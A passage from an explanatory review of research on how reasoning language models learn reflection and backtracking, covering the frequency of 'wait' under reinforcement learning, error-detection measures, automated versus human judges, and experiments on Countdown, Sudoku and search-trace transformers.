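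Once a model uses "wait," RL can make the word much more common, barely change its frequency, or remove it, depending on the starting model and the training recipe.

| Starting model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B base model | 5.07 | 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B base model | 4.95 | 6.62 |
| OLMo-3 7B, after fine-tuning | 3.86 | 4.52 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B, after fine-tuning | 4.52 | 4.23 |
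| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, after fine-tuning on planted "Wait," | 7.52 | 0 |

The first two rows are released zero-RL models. OLMo-3's rate peaked at 17.0 at step 1,900 and then fell. These figures depend heavily on how the researchers sample answers. At a lower temperature, which makes the model's choices less random, the final OLMo-3 model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens.

Reinforcement learning can make the same base model use "wait" more or less often, depending on the training recipe. Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo-3 base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which has no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The rate of "wait" ended at 0.81 times its original value, whereas the released recipe had raised it to 1.58 times by the same step. The study doesn't establish which difference between the recipes is responsible.

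For the experiment in the last row, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which didn't use "wait", on 512 correct solutions with sentences that opened with "Wait,". They predicted that RL would then make the word more common. Instead, after RL the model wrote it zero times in about 3 million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

The limit on answer length doesn't seem to explain why the word disappeared. Almost half the fine-tuned model's answers hit the 3,072-token limit and so earned no reward, which might have penalised any habit that made answers longer. But the word disappeared just as thoroughly with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

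The planted "Wait," may not have done anything useful. In a parallel experiment, the researchers replaced "Wait," with "Next," in the same solutions, and RL removed about 88% of those too. If one opener can replace the other without disturbing the reasoning, the solutions probably taught the model to write "Wait," without teaching it to recheck anything. OLMo-3, by contrast, had learned from traces that included recoveries from mistakes. RL could then have kept the word in OLMo-3 and removed it from the other model because something useful tended to follow it only in OLMo-3. This would fit the mixed view, though the two experiments also used different models and training recipes.

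RL also changed how OLMo-3 used "wait". Before RL, 88.9% of occurrences had the standard form "Wait," with a capital and a comma, but only 37.5% did afterwards. Sentences that began with the word shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1. On one problem, the base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?", while the final model wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1." and used the word 36 times, sometimes only to restate values that were already correct.

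### How well "wait" tracks errors

A model that writes "wait" more often may be finding more errors, or it may just be writing the word more often, error or not. Essential AI's experiments couldn't tell which, because they used only faulty reasoning. Kou and colleagues tested correct reasoning too. They took the first steps of a correct solution, made a copy with one arithmetic error, and had the model continue both. They then checked whether a reflection marker appeared within two sentences.

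This gives a hit rate *H*, the share of faulty openings that led to a marker, and a false-alarm rate *F*, the share of correct ones that did. Two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separate accuracy from readiness to respond:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, *d*′, is 0 if the model writes markers equally often after right and wrong steps, and rises as the model distinguishes the two better. The criterion, *c*, falls as the model writes markers more often after both right and wrong steps. The table gives the results for "wait" alone.

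| | OLMo-3 base model | After zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.46 | 0.01 |

For the base model, *z*(*H*) is about −0.073 and *z*(*F*) about −0.845, a difference of 0.77. RL made the model both better at distinguishing errors and more prone to object. On the study's main measure, which counts any reflection marker, sensitivity also rose, from 0.57 to 1.09, and the criterion fell from 0.11 to −0.24.

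"Wait" remains an unreliable sign of an error even with better detection. If one step in ten were wrong, the rates in the table imply that about 21% of the base model's uses of "wait" would follow an error, compared with about 24% of the trained model's.

These results contradicted the researchers' prediction that reward would weaken the link between errors and "wait". The rise in sensitivity better fits the rival account, in which reward improves error detection. It is also some of the best evidence that RL can improve a model's judgement as well as make it reflect more often. But it comes from one training run and from simple arithmetic errors that the researchers inserted. In the two OLMo-3 models fine-tuned before RL, sensitivity changed much less, rising from 0.82 to 1.02 in one and falling from 0.97 to 0.86 in the other.

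The researchers also inserted "Wait," after correct steps, which should distinguish the accounts more clearly. According to an automated judge, the base model revised the step in 11.7% of cases after "Wait," and 5.0% after "Next,". After RL, the figures were 20.8% and 5.5%. This would suggest that the word had become a trigger for revision, but the judge found only 27% of the revisions that human annotators identified in a sample of the same continuations. A second, rule-based measure showed no effect but was even less reliable, so it remains unclear whether "Wait," had become a trigger.

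### Automated judges and human readers

An unreliable judge is a problem for other research too, because many studies use a language model to decide whether reasoning contains reflection. Kou and colleagues tested two such judges on 60 sentences, some from the OLMo-3 base model and some from late in its zero-RL run. Ten annotators with PhD-level training, who didn't know the judges' answers, discussed each sentence and agreed on whether it revised anything. The researchers then weighted the results to estimate how common revisions were in each model's output.

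| Who judged | Revisions in the base model | Revisions after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Revisions had become much more common according to the human annotators and one of the judges, but had halved according to the other judge. The second judge agreed fairly well with the annotators overall, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.71 for the first. Its mistakes were concentrated in the base model's sentences, many of which it wrongly labeled as revisions, and this was enough to reverse the trend.

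A judge's labels can therefore match human labels on most sentences and still lead to the wrong conclusion about how training changed a model. This casts some doubt on other results that depend on a single judge, including the rise in backtracking that Zeng and colleagues measured with GPT-4o, although a larger judge may well do better. The human labels are also imprecise, with a 95% interval for the later figure from 4.4% to 36.0%, but they still suggest that OLMo-3's zero-RL run increased real revision and not just the use of "wait".

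### Machine-written traces as the immediate source

OLMo-3 and fine-tuned Qwen models seem to learn to write "wait" mostly from text that other models wrote, so the claim that they copy reflection from people also depends on an inference about where those other models learned it.

The stage direction that DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote before one "Wait" almost certainly came from human writing. OLMo-3's pretraining checkpoints, trained mostly on web pages, produced at least a couple of reflective uses of the word. Human text evidently contains such uses, but at a far lower rate than the output of reasoning models. If the estimate from the audit is roughly right, mid-training made them several hundred times as common. Something other than ordinary human writing must have made "wait" so common in the traces.

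Reward in an earlier model may be one source of "wait" in open models' training data. The word became common in R1-Zero during RL, some of R1-Zero's output went into R1's training, and R1's traces were then used to train smaller models. "Wait" may therefore have come from human writing, become common through reward, and reached the smaller models by copying. A study of only the smaller models would correctly find that they got the word from training data, but it would miss how reward had helped put it there.

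Nobody outside the companies can check how "wait" became common in the other sources. The QwQ team has not released the data for its initial fine-tuning, and OpenAI and Google haven't disclosed how o4-mini and Gemini learned to reason. People may have written some of the first traces to include second thoughts, or the developers may have selected traces that contained them. How much human writing and reward each contributed to the word's frequency depends on which of these happened.

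More open models are being trained on these traces. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training one on the same mixture as OLMo-3, with extra error-recovery data in one version. All four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested already write "wait" about once or twice per 1,000 tokens, so a zero-RL run on any of them couldn't show whether reward would have introduced the word.

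## Experiments that change what the model reads

Training records can show that a model began to write "wait" after reading certain data, but many other things usually change at the same stage. A more direct test is to train copies of one model on different text, give each copy the same reinforcement learning (RL), and compare the results. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) ran several such tests in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, using a number game called Countdown.

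### Two base models and a number game

A Countdown player has to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing a few given numbers. If the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, a player might first try (30 − 25) × 4 + 3, which gives 23. Going back to 30 − 25 and adding the 3 before multiplying gives (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. There are at most 3,888 ways to combine all four numbers, so a second or third attempt has a fair chance of success. Checking is also unusually easy because the target is given. Most mathematics problems don't provide a number to check the answer against, so reflection may be more useful in Countdown than elsewhere.

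Gandhi and colleagues trained two similarly sized base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical outcome-reward RL for 250 steps. Both started with low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

To look for the cause, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the models' answers: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before RL, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while Llama showed very little of either throughout. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model from the same family, also backtracked little before RL, so size alone did not produce frequent backtracking.

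At first, Qwen checked its work by writing verdicts such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". By the end of training, it often just tried one combination after another until one worked. Rewarding Qwen preserved the search but removed much of the commentary, as one would expect if the commentary did little to help it find answers. The commentary may still have helped Qwen learn to search.

### Priming a model with examples of backtracking

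Qwen and Llama were pretrained on different text, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reflection. Gandhi and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, solve Countdown puzzles using only the behaviours they specified. They made five sets of 1,000 solutions and fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama on each set before RL. One set showed only backtracking, three combined backtracking with one other behaviour, and the last showed all four behaviours.

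After this priming, Llama improved substantially during RL and matched or exceeded Qwen. In the model primed with all four behaviours, RL made backtracking and verification more common, and setting subgoals and working backwards rarer. The examples had supplied these behaviours and RL selected among them, much as the mixed view would predict.

Each extra token gives a model more computation, so the researchers tested whether longer answers help by themselves. They primed Llama with chains of thought that were either empty or filled with placeholder tokens to match the length of the real ones. Llama then reached only about 30% to 35%, roughly the same as with no priming. Fine-tuning on empty chains also harmed Qwen, which stopped showing its earlier behaviours. RL did not restore them, even though Qwen had learned them once and they were still useful for the task.

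In another condition, every example showed the four behaviours but ended in a wrong answer. Llama did just as well after RL as it had with correct examples. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours matter more than correctness. However, a failed solution can still contain good checks. A trace that gets 23, compares it with the target of 32, and tries something else is a good example of reflection even if it never reaches the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that Llama could have learned from examples of bad checking.

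These experiments are good evidence that reading about second thoughts can cause a model to use them and makes RL more effective. They are weaker evidence that such reading is necessary. Each RL run included about 256,000 attempts, roughly a twentieth as many as the R1-Zero run, so Llama had fewer chances to discover a rare behaviour. Zeng and colleagues also found that verification became three to four times as common in a larger Llama model during RL, without any priming.

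### Rewriting mathematical web pages

Examples of Countdown may teach a model only how to play Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also changed the more general text Llama was trained on. They first used Qwen-2.5-32B to look for the four behaviours in 200,000 documents sampled from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical text from the web. Verification and backtracking were infrequent even in these documents, which fits DeepSeek's observation that people usually write up the approach that worked. The count does not show whether the few examples came mostly from forum threads, lecture notes or other kinds of page.

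The researchers then built two small training sets from OpenWebMath, one from documents with the behaviours and one from documents with almost none. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite every document as a question, a passage of first-person thinking and an answer, so that both sets had the same format. Each set contained 8.3 million tokens, about a thousandth as much as the "thinking" data in OLMo-3's mid-training. They continued Llama's pretraining on one set or the other, then trained it on Countdown with RL.

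The copy trained on the reflection-rich set reached about the same accuracy as Qwen and kept using the behaviours throughout RL. The other copy improved only a little and behaved much like the original Llama. Both had trained on rewritten mathematics in the same format, so the difference probably came from the behaviours. The effect carried over from web mathematics to a number game.

The human authors' own words might not have had the same effect. Gandhi and colleagues say the rewriting preserved what each document contained, but they explain in an appendix that they told Qwen-2.5-32B to include the behaviours in one set and gave no such instruction for the other. Qwen may therefore have added a good deal of reflection to the reflective set. The experiment changed how much reflection Llama read, but it does not show how much of that reflection came from people.

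Mid-training can have a similar effect on a larger scale. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) cites the OctoThinker project, in which Wang and colleagues mid-trained Llama models on structured reasoning data. Those models then did about as well in RL as stronger Qwen base models, which supports the view that Qwen's advantage in RL comes from its data rather than its design. But structured reasoning data teaches much more than reflection, so this result is weaker evidence about reflection than the comparison between the two rewritten sets.

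### How many wrong turns to demonstrate

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) controlled the exact number of wrong turns in each example to test whether more backtracking helps more. They used small Qwen and Llama models that had already learned to follow instructions, and puzzles whose answers a program can check.

Cai and colleagues first tried RL with no examples. On most of their eight tasks, the model learned to reason without backtracking. On Countdown it did backtrack, but in a disorganised way, often repeating a whole calculation instead of finding the faulty step. They suspect it picked up this habit in pretraining. These retries resemble the first revisions that the convergence explanation relies on, but the model had already read human text, so the experiment can't show that they would arise without it.

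On Sudoku, RL without examples failed. The reward was 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for correct formatting, and the model's average stayed at 0.1. It had learned the format but never solved a puzzle, so the reward gave it no information about how to solve one. Sudoku is hard in a way that should make backtracking useful, but the model did not learn to backtrack from difficulty alone.

The researchers then wrote examples for three tasks. For Countdown and Sudoku, a search program found the solution and added a chosen number of detours. In each detour, the reasoning enters a wrong branch, returns to the last sound decision and continues correctly. In the third task, ARC-1D, the model must work out a rule from examples of how one row of numbers changes into another, then apply it to a new row. A detour in this task meant trying a wrong rule first. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning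 on these examples and then RL. For Sudoku, the last two columns are for 5 and 10 backtracks instead of 2 and 3.

| Task and model | No backtracks | 1 | 2 (Sudoku: 5) | 3 (Sudoku: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-1D, Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| ARC-1D, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| ARC-1D, Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5% | 85.3% | 87.2% | 82.6% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
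| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Countdown, Llama-3.2-3B | 37.6% | 63.0% | 48.2% | 44.4% |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 28.0% |
| Sudoku, Llama-3.2-3B | 9.6% | 23.4% | 25.2% | 26.9% |

All three models did best with no backtracks on ARC-1D, one on Countdown, and five or ten on Sudoku. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks call for more backtracking. The Countdown result is the best supported, because a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, also did best with one backtrack (47.6%, against 35.2% with none and 29.3% with three). The Sudoku results are erratic. Qwen2.5-3B scored 28.9% with five backtracks but zero with one and with ten, which looks more like unstable training than a real benefit from using five. Three tasks that also differ in other ways are too few to establish a general relationship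 between difficulty and backtracking.

With flawless examples (first column), the models solved 10% to 14% of the Sudoku puzzles, whereas models trained by RL with no examples had solved none. So the models learned something besides backtracking from the examples, probably how to lay out a solution one cell at a time. Adding wrong turns to the examples roughly doubled or tripled the best scores. On ARC-1D, where a model can often pick the right rule at once, adding wrong turns slightly hurt performance. This agrees with the theoretical result that backtracking helps only if the model sometimes can't tell which move is right.

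### Reflection that does not fit the question

Cai and colleagues also tested how bad the examples can get before they stop helping. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on short solutions written by a copy of the model that had been trained with RL. On most tasks, solutions with wrong answers helped nearly as much as solutions with right ones. This agrees with the finding that Llama could learn from failed attempts at Countdown, although the short solutions seldom contained backtracking.

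In a second experiment, they shuffled their best examples of backtracking so that each question came with the reasoning for a different question. The wording and the number of wrong turns stayed the same, but RL now led to almost no improvement. On Countdown and ARC-1D, the reward rose slightly over the first 60 to 80 updates and then stopped rising.

These results suggest that a model needs examples that contain reasoning about the question asked, even if that reasoning fails. Copying the outward form of reflection is not enough, which may also be why the "Wait," that Kou and colleagues planted disappeared during RL. However, shuffling the examples not only removes their meaning but also teaches the model to answer a different question from the one it was asked, and Cai and colleagues found that RL could not undo this. A better control would keep each solution with its own question but move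 the backtracks to places where nothing had gone wrong.

### Models trained only on invented problems

All the models described so far were trained on large amounts of web text before researchers altered their training. Zhang and colleagues instead trained small models, with 100 million parameters, entirely on generated arithmetic problems. Each problem starts as a graph in which some quantities depend on others, and the number of links equals the number of operations needed to solve the problem. A program then turns the graph into a story, so the same calculation can be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The researchers knew exactly which operations, problem lengths and stories a model had been trained on at every stage.

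In one experiment, researchers pretrained models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with RL on problems from a chosen range of difficulty. They measured success within 128 attempts (pass@128), counting an attempt as a success only if every step and the answer were correct. On problems of the lengths seen in pretraining, RL raised accuracy on a single attempt but left pass@128 unchanged. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range, raised pass@128 both on problems of that length and on those with 15 to 20. The largest gain was 42 percentage points.

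This helps reconcile the conflicting findings on whether RL adds abilities. If pretraining has already covered a task well, RL can only make good answers more frequent. If the task is slightly too hard for the model, RL can extend the model's abilities. The model learns little from tasks far beyond its reach, which is also why Cai and colleagues' model learned nothing from Sudoku.

A second experiment tested what happens when something is missing from pretraining altogether. The pretraining data included problems of every length for one kind of story, context A. It included a second kind, context B, only in the simplest problems, those with two operations, and the researchers varied how often these appeared. RL then used both contexts equally, with problems of up to 20 operations.

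When context B was absent from pretraining or made up 0.1% of it, the models did not learn to solve problems there through RL. At 1%, they learned to solve even the longest problems, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 percentage points. The models had never seen a long problem in context B before RL, so they must have combined long chains of reasoning from one context with simple examples from the other. On the longer problems, they also produced structures that were not close copies of those in context A. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL can't create an ability "from a void" but can build a great deal from a little relevant experience.

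If the same held for reflection, RL would need some corrections in the pretraining data, though a small share might be enough. That would favour the copying explanation. But the comparison is uncertain, because the experiment varied stories rather than ways of reasoning. A model that has never seen a story's vocabulary is very unlikely to write about it correctly. Revision might not need special vocabulary, since a model that can do a sum once can do it again. The failure at 0.1% is more interesting than the failure at zero, because 0.1% of 10 billion tokens is still about 10 million. It suggests that rare examples can be too diluted for RL to use.

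With the same total compute, mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. A modest amount of mid-training and a lot of RL gave the best results on those problems, which fits the idea that a model gets its first examples from text and RL then extends what it learned from them.

### Puzzles with missing combinations

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, also trained a small model from scratch and left certain patterns out of its data. They first trained the 124-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text, so only its later training was synthetic. A quarter of that pretraining text came from the Dolmino mixture, which the researchers credit to the Olmo 3 project, so it may have included some machine-written reasoning traces.

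The synthetic part consisted of puzzles about people living on different floors of a tower. To place Maya from one clue, a solver must find whoever lives at the top, look up that person's best friend, look up the friend's own best friend, and count up 8 floors from there. If Nora lives on the highest floor, her best friend is Mia, and Mia's best friend is Felix on floor 29, then Maya is on floor 37. The mid-training examples showed how to find the person on the highest floor and how to look up a best friend, but never combined the two. RL then introduced puzzles that required such combinations.

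A program wrote the mid-training solutions by eliminating impossible floors one clue at a time, without guessing and going back. After mid-training, the model solved 87% of new puzzles of the familiar kind but hardly any with the missing combinations. The table shows results for the standard sequence of mid-training followed by RL, averaged over two runs. The last two rows come from a longer RL run that also included puzzles with 10 or 11 people.

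| Puzzles with missing combinations | Accuracy before and after RL | Solved within 16 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 people | 1.86% → 24.54% | 12.8% → 73.5% |
| 10 or 11 people | 0.03% → 16.91% | 0.4% → 64.8% |
| 12 people | 0% → 5.58% | 0% → 35.9% |

In the last row, the model failed all 65,536 of its attempts at 12-person puzzles before RL, and neither mid-training nor RL included puzzles of that size. RL on smaller puzzles still taught it to solve some of them. This is good evidence that RL can produce answers that would otherwise be too rare to observe, if easier problems lead up to them. Mid-training also appears to have been essential. A model with only ordinary pretraining solved none of the puzzles, including the familiar kind, so RL would have had no successes to reinforce.

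More passes through the examples did not always help. A model trained on them for two passes reached 24.54% accuracy on the 8- and 9-person puzzles after RL, while one trained for four passes reached 15.15%, despite being slightly better before RL. A model that has copied its examples closely may try fewer alternatives, leaving fewer for RL to reinforce. Song and colleagues got their best final accuracy by spreading the mid-training examples through the end of pretraining and through RL, instead of using them in a separate stage.

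Accuracy figures can't show whether the model had begun to reflect. The mid-training solutions contain no wrong turns, so any backtracking that appeared after RL would suggest that reward had produced it, though it could also have come from the pretraining text. But these puzzles may not require backtracking. The researchers kept only puzzles that a solver could finish by elimination, so a careful model always has a safe next step. A similar experiment with puzzles that require guessing, such as hard Sudoku, would test the convergence explanation much better.

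### Removing reflection from a full corpus

None of these experiments removed reflection from an entire pretraining corpus before applying RL. Gandhi and colleagues came closest with a dataset that contained almost no reflection, but they trained Llama on it after the model had been fully pretrained on unfiltered text. The synthetic studies controlled the data much more tightly, but they varied stories and combinations of steps instead of corrections. Applying RL to a model pretrained on a filtered corpus would show whether reward can produce reflection in a model that knows human language but has seen very few examples of people changing their minds.

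Such a filter would be hard to build. Suppose a corpus has 5 billion pages and one in 1,000 contains a correction. A filter that removed 99% of these would still leave 50,000 pages, and 1,000 examples were enough to change how Llama responded to RL. But Llama was trained on those examples all together just before RL, whereas the leftover pages would make up only 0.001% of the corpus, which might be too little to matter. Researchers could measure this by filtering copies of the corpus to different degrees, training a model on each copy, and then running the same RL on every model.

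Researchers would also need to control for what else the filter removed. Corrections tend to appear in forum threads and discussions of code, so deleting those pages would also remove a lot of mathematics and programming. A fair comparison would use a second copy of the corpus, with an equal amount of similar text that contains no corrections removed. A filter that looks for phrases such as "I made a mistake" would miss search traces and recoveries that nobody comments on, so those would need separate treatment.

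A simpler approach is to train only on text written before language models were common. This would exclude the machine-written traces that made "wait" so frequent in recent models, but keep the corrections that people wrote. If RL then made reflection common, machine-written traces could not be its only source. The model could still have learned reflection from people, so their corrections would also need to be filtered out to test whether a hard task can produce it without examples to copy.

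## Transformers trained from scratch on search traces

Filtering every correction out of human text is difficult, but researchers can instead train a model on no human text. Since 2024, several groups have trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on records of search algorithms solving puzzles. These models start from random numbers and are not trained on ordinary prose. One has a vocabulary of only 74 tokens. If such a model backtracks, it learned to either from the search records or because backtracking was rewarded during training.

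### How to write a search as text

Depth-first search follows one line of moves to its end, then returns to the most recent choice and tries the next option. The table shows a search for a Countdown solution with a target of 16. It simplifies a trace from *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) and leaves out a second failed branch.

| Numbers available | Move | What follows |
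|---|---|---|
| 96, 11, 78, 22 | 96 − 78 = 18 | Continue with 11, 22, 18 |
| 11, 22, 18 | 22 − 11 = 11 | Continue with 18, 11 |
| 18, 11 | 18 − 11 = 7 | Not 16 |
| 18, 11 | 18 + 11 = 29 | Not 16, so go back to 11, 22, 18 |
| 11, 22, 18 | 22 ÷ 11 = 2 | Continue with 18, 2 |
| 18, 2 | 18 − 2 = 16 | Target reached |

A search trace is the text a program prints as it searches, with one line for each step, including dead ends. The transformer learns to write these traces by next-token prediction, just as a language model learns to write prose.

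The trace contains a simple kind of reflection. But the algorithm never makes an arithmetic mistake, so the trace shows how to recover from an unlucky choice, not from an error.

Some search traces contain backtracking but have no word for it. A\*, a standard method for finding shortest paths, keeps a list of places it could explore next. It always picks the one with the lowest total of distance travelled so far and estimated distance still to go. *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) recorded "create" when A\* added a place to its list and "close" when it explored one, each followed by the place's coordinates and the two distances. When A\* leaves a route, the next "close" is for a place somewhere else.

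### Training on dead ends as well as solutions

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model learns more from whole searches than from clean solutions in *Stream of Search (SoS)*. They used Countdown, the same game as the priming experiments on Llama a year later. They generated 500,000 puzzles with four numbers each and used 12 search programs to produce one trace per puzzle. The programs searched either depth-first or level by level, using a rule of thumb to judge which numbers looked promising. About 57% of the traces reached the target.

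They then trained two models with 250 million parameters from scratch. One learned from the search traces, including the failed ones, and the other from a correct solution to every puzzle. On new sets of numbers, the search model solved 51.27% of puzzles and the solution model 25.73%, even though the search model had seen only about 285,000 successful examples. The search model made about two arithmetic errors per trace.

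Some of the difference may come from the number of attempts, though, because the search model could try many combinations within a single answer and the solution model could try only one.

Lehnert and colleagues found a similar benefit with mazes and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one bad push can make a solution impossible. With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, models that learned A\*'s traces as well as the shortest paths did much better than models that learned only the paths, even much larger ones. In Sokoban the difference was small. Models with 45 million parameters found the shortest solution to 90.8% of 200 test puzzles when trained on traces, and 86.8% when trained on solutions alone.

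Models may not need to see dead ends in training even to solve mazes. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) describes models that saw only solutions in training, but learned to predict several steps of the path instead of just the next one. One such model solved 85.5% of 30-by-30 mazes, while a model nearly twice as large, trained on the same kind of data by ordinary next-token prediction, solved 13.3%. A model trained to predict several steps also compared well with those that had learned from A\*'s traces on 100,000 mazes. Traces may therefore help partly by giving a model practice in looking ahead, which it can also learn without writing out wrong turns.

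### Backtracking and repeated attempts at equal cost

For each game, Qin and colleagues trained a backtracking model on depth-first traces and a direct model on the same traces with only the successful path kept. To remove the advantage of extra attempts, they gave both models the same amount of computation. The direct model made several independent attempts at each test puzzle and succeeded if any was right.

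A long trace is expensive because each new token draws on all the tokens before it. Qin and colleagues estimate the cost of writing *T* tokens as

*L* × [*cT* + *dT*(*T* + 1)/2]

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the width of the network, and *c* a fixed cost per token in each layer. Their Countdown model has 17 million parameters, with *L* = 8, *d* = 512 and *c* of about 2.2 million. One search of 4,096 tokens costs this model about as much as 11 direct answers of 512 tokens, although it is only eight times as long.

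The direct model did better than the backtracking model on Countdown at every level of computation, but the backtracking model did better on hard Sudoku puzzles, with only about 20 of the 81 squares filled in.

The Countdown result has several causes. The backtracking model copied the inefficiencies of depth-first search, so puzzles that took the algorithm many attempts tended to take the model many attempts too. The direct model solved most of its puzzles in fewer than ten attempts. Making the backtracking model larger didn't help, because it was already close to the limit set by its training data, in which the search solved only 57% of puzzles. Larger backtracking models did improve in Sudoku, where the search had solved about 98%.

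Writing out every step also hurt performance. Qin and colleagues shortened the Countdown traces by skipping one intermediate step, so that the model had to work it out internally. With the shortened traces, the model solved 124 of 200 test puzzles instead of 102, about as many as the direct model. It solved 41 puzzles that it had missed with the full traces, but failed on 19 that it had solved before.

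Task length also mattered. A four-number Countdown puzzle takes three moves, whereas a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 squares to fill. The researchers lengthened the Countdown task by joining two puzzles, which narrowed the direct model's lead and in some cases reversed it. They shortened the Sudokus by filling in ten more squares of each, which narrowed the backtracking model's lead for models with 38 million parameters, but the results for smaller models were unclear. These findings broadly agree with Yu and colleagues' theorem that backtracking helps on long problems and can hurt on short ones.

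The direct model also relied on a perfect external check to pick out the correct attempt. When Qin and colleagues instead took its most frequent answer, it did only about as well as with a single attempt. They note that this is a harsh test for Countdown, because a puzzle can have several correct solutions. Still, the direct model's lead would probably shrink on problems where answers are hard to check and a model has to judge its own attempts.

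### Internal signs of error without any examples of error

In Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied mistakes instead of dead ends. They trained models from scratch on school mathematics problems written by a program. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the numbers of backpacks in different rooms of a school, and the solution works them out one at a time. The numbers never exceed 22, which keeps the arithmetic easy. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity before working out everything it depends on.

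Some of the models had trained only on correct solutions. To test whether these models' hidden states contained information about their mistakes, the researchers used a probe, a small addition trained to read information from a model's hidden states. The probe predicted whether a quantity was ready to be computed, and it was right 99% of the time overall. When a model had just named a quantity too early, the probe predicted "not ready" in about 60% of cases.

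The models therefore often held information about a mistake immediately after making it, although their training data contained no mistakes, corrections or human writing. This supports the version of the convergence explanation in which the hard task is prediction itself. However, the probe shows only that the information was present, not that the model used it. A model trained on flawless solutions has no examples of a step being withdrawn, so it continues after a mistake. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this is at most monitoring without control.

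Ye and colleagues then had an outside program control when the model retried. Whenever the probe indicated a mistake, the program deleted the latest sentence and the model wrote another, with up to ten retries per solution. On problems with 23 operations, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector would have raised it much further, so the probe's few errors prevented much of the possible gain. The gain may also have been small because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) traces many of these mistakes to systematic errors in what the model represents internally, some of which a probe can find before the model has written its first step.

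Training on corrections worked much better. The researchers inserted mistakes into the solutions, each followed immediately by a special token meaning "go back" and then by a correct step. Inserting mistakes with a probability of 50% at every step raised accuracy on the same problems from 78% to about 95%, even though the models saw fewer problems because the total amount of training text was unchanged. The models did not learn to make mistakes just to correct them, except to some extent at the highest mistake rates. Models trained with a 20% probability of a mistake at each step went back less than 0.3 times per problem on average.

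The timing of the corrections mattered. The researchers took a model trained on flawless solutions and fine-tuned it on corrections with LoRA, which changes only a small number of parameters. Accuracy did not improve significantly, and sometimes fell. Retraining all the parameters worked, but it took as much text as the original pretraining. Llama, by contrast, needed only 1,000 examples of backtracking before it improved during RL. This may be because Llama had already been trained on many human corrections, but the methods and tasks also differed.

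### Corrections where nothing was wrong

Cai and colleagues paired questions with the wrong reasoning, which left open whether a model can learn from corrections that are in the right solution but don't follow a real mistake. Ye and colleagues came close to answering this. A program took the opening words of a later step in a correct solution, inserted them earlier, and added the "go back" token after them. Some of these steps were premature, but others would have been fine where they were inserted. The table shows average accuracy across all their tests.

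| Probability of a correction at each step | Real mistakes | Possibly fake mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 74.6% |

At low rates, the possibly fake mistakes helped about as much as the real ones, because withdrawing a step that belongs later discourages the model from skipping ahead. At a rate of 50%, real mistakes brought a further gain, but the possibly fake ones did serious harm, probably because the model learned to withdraw good steps. A model can therefore benefit even when some corrections don't follow errors, but whether they do matters much more when corrections are very common.

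### Learning when to go back

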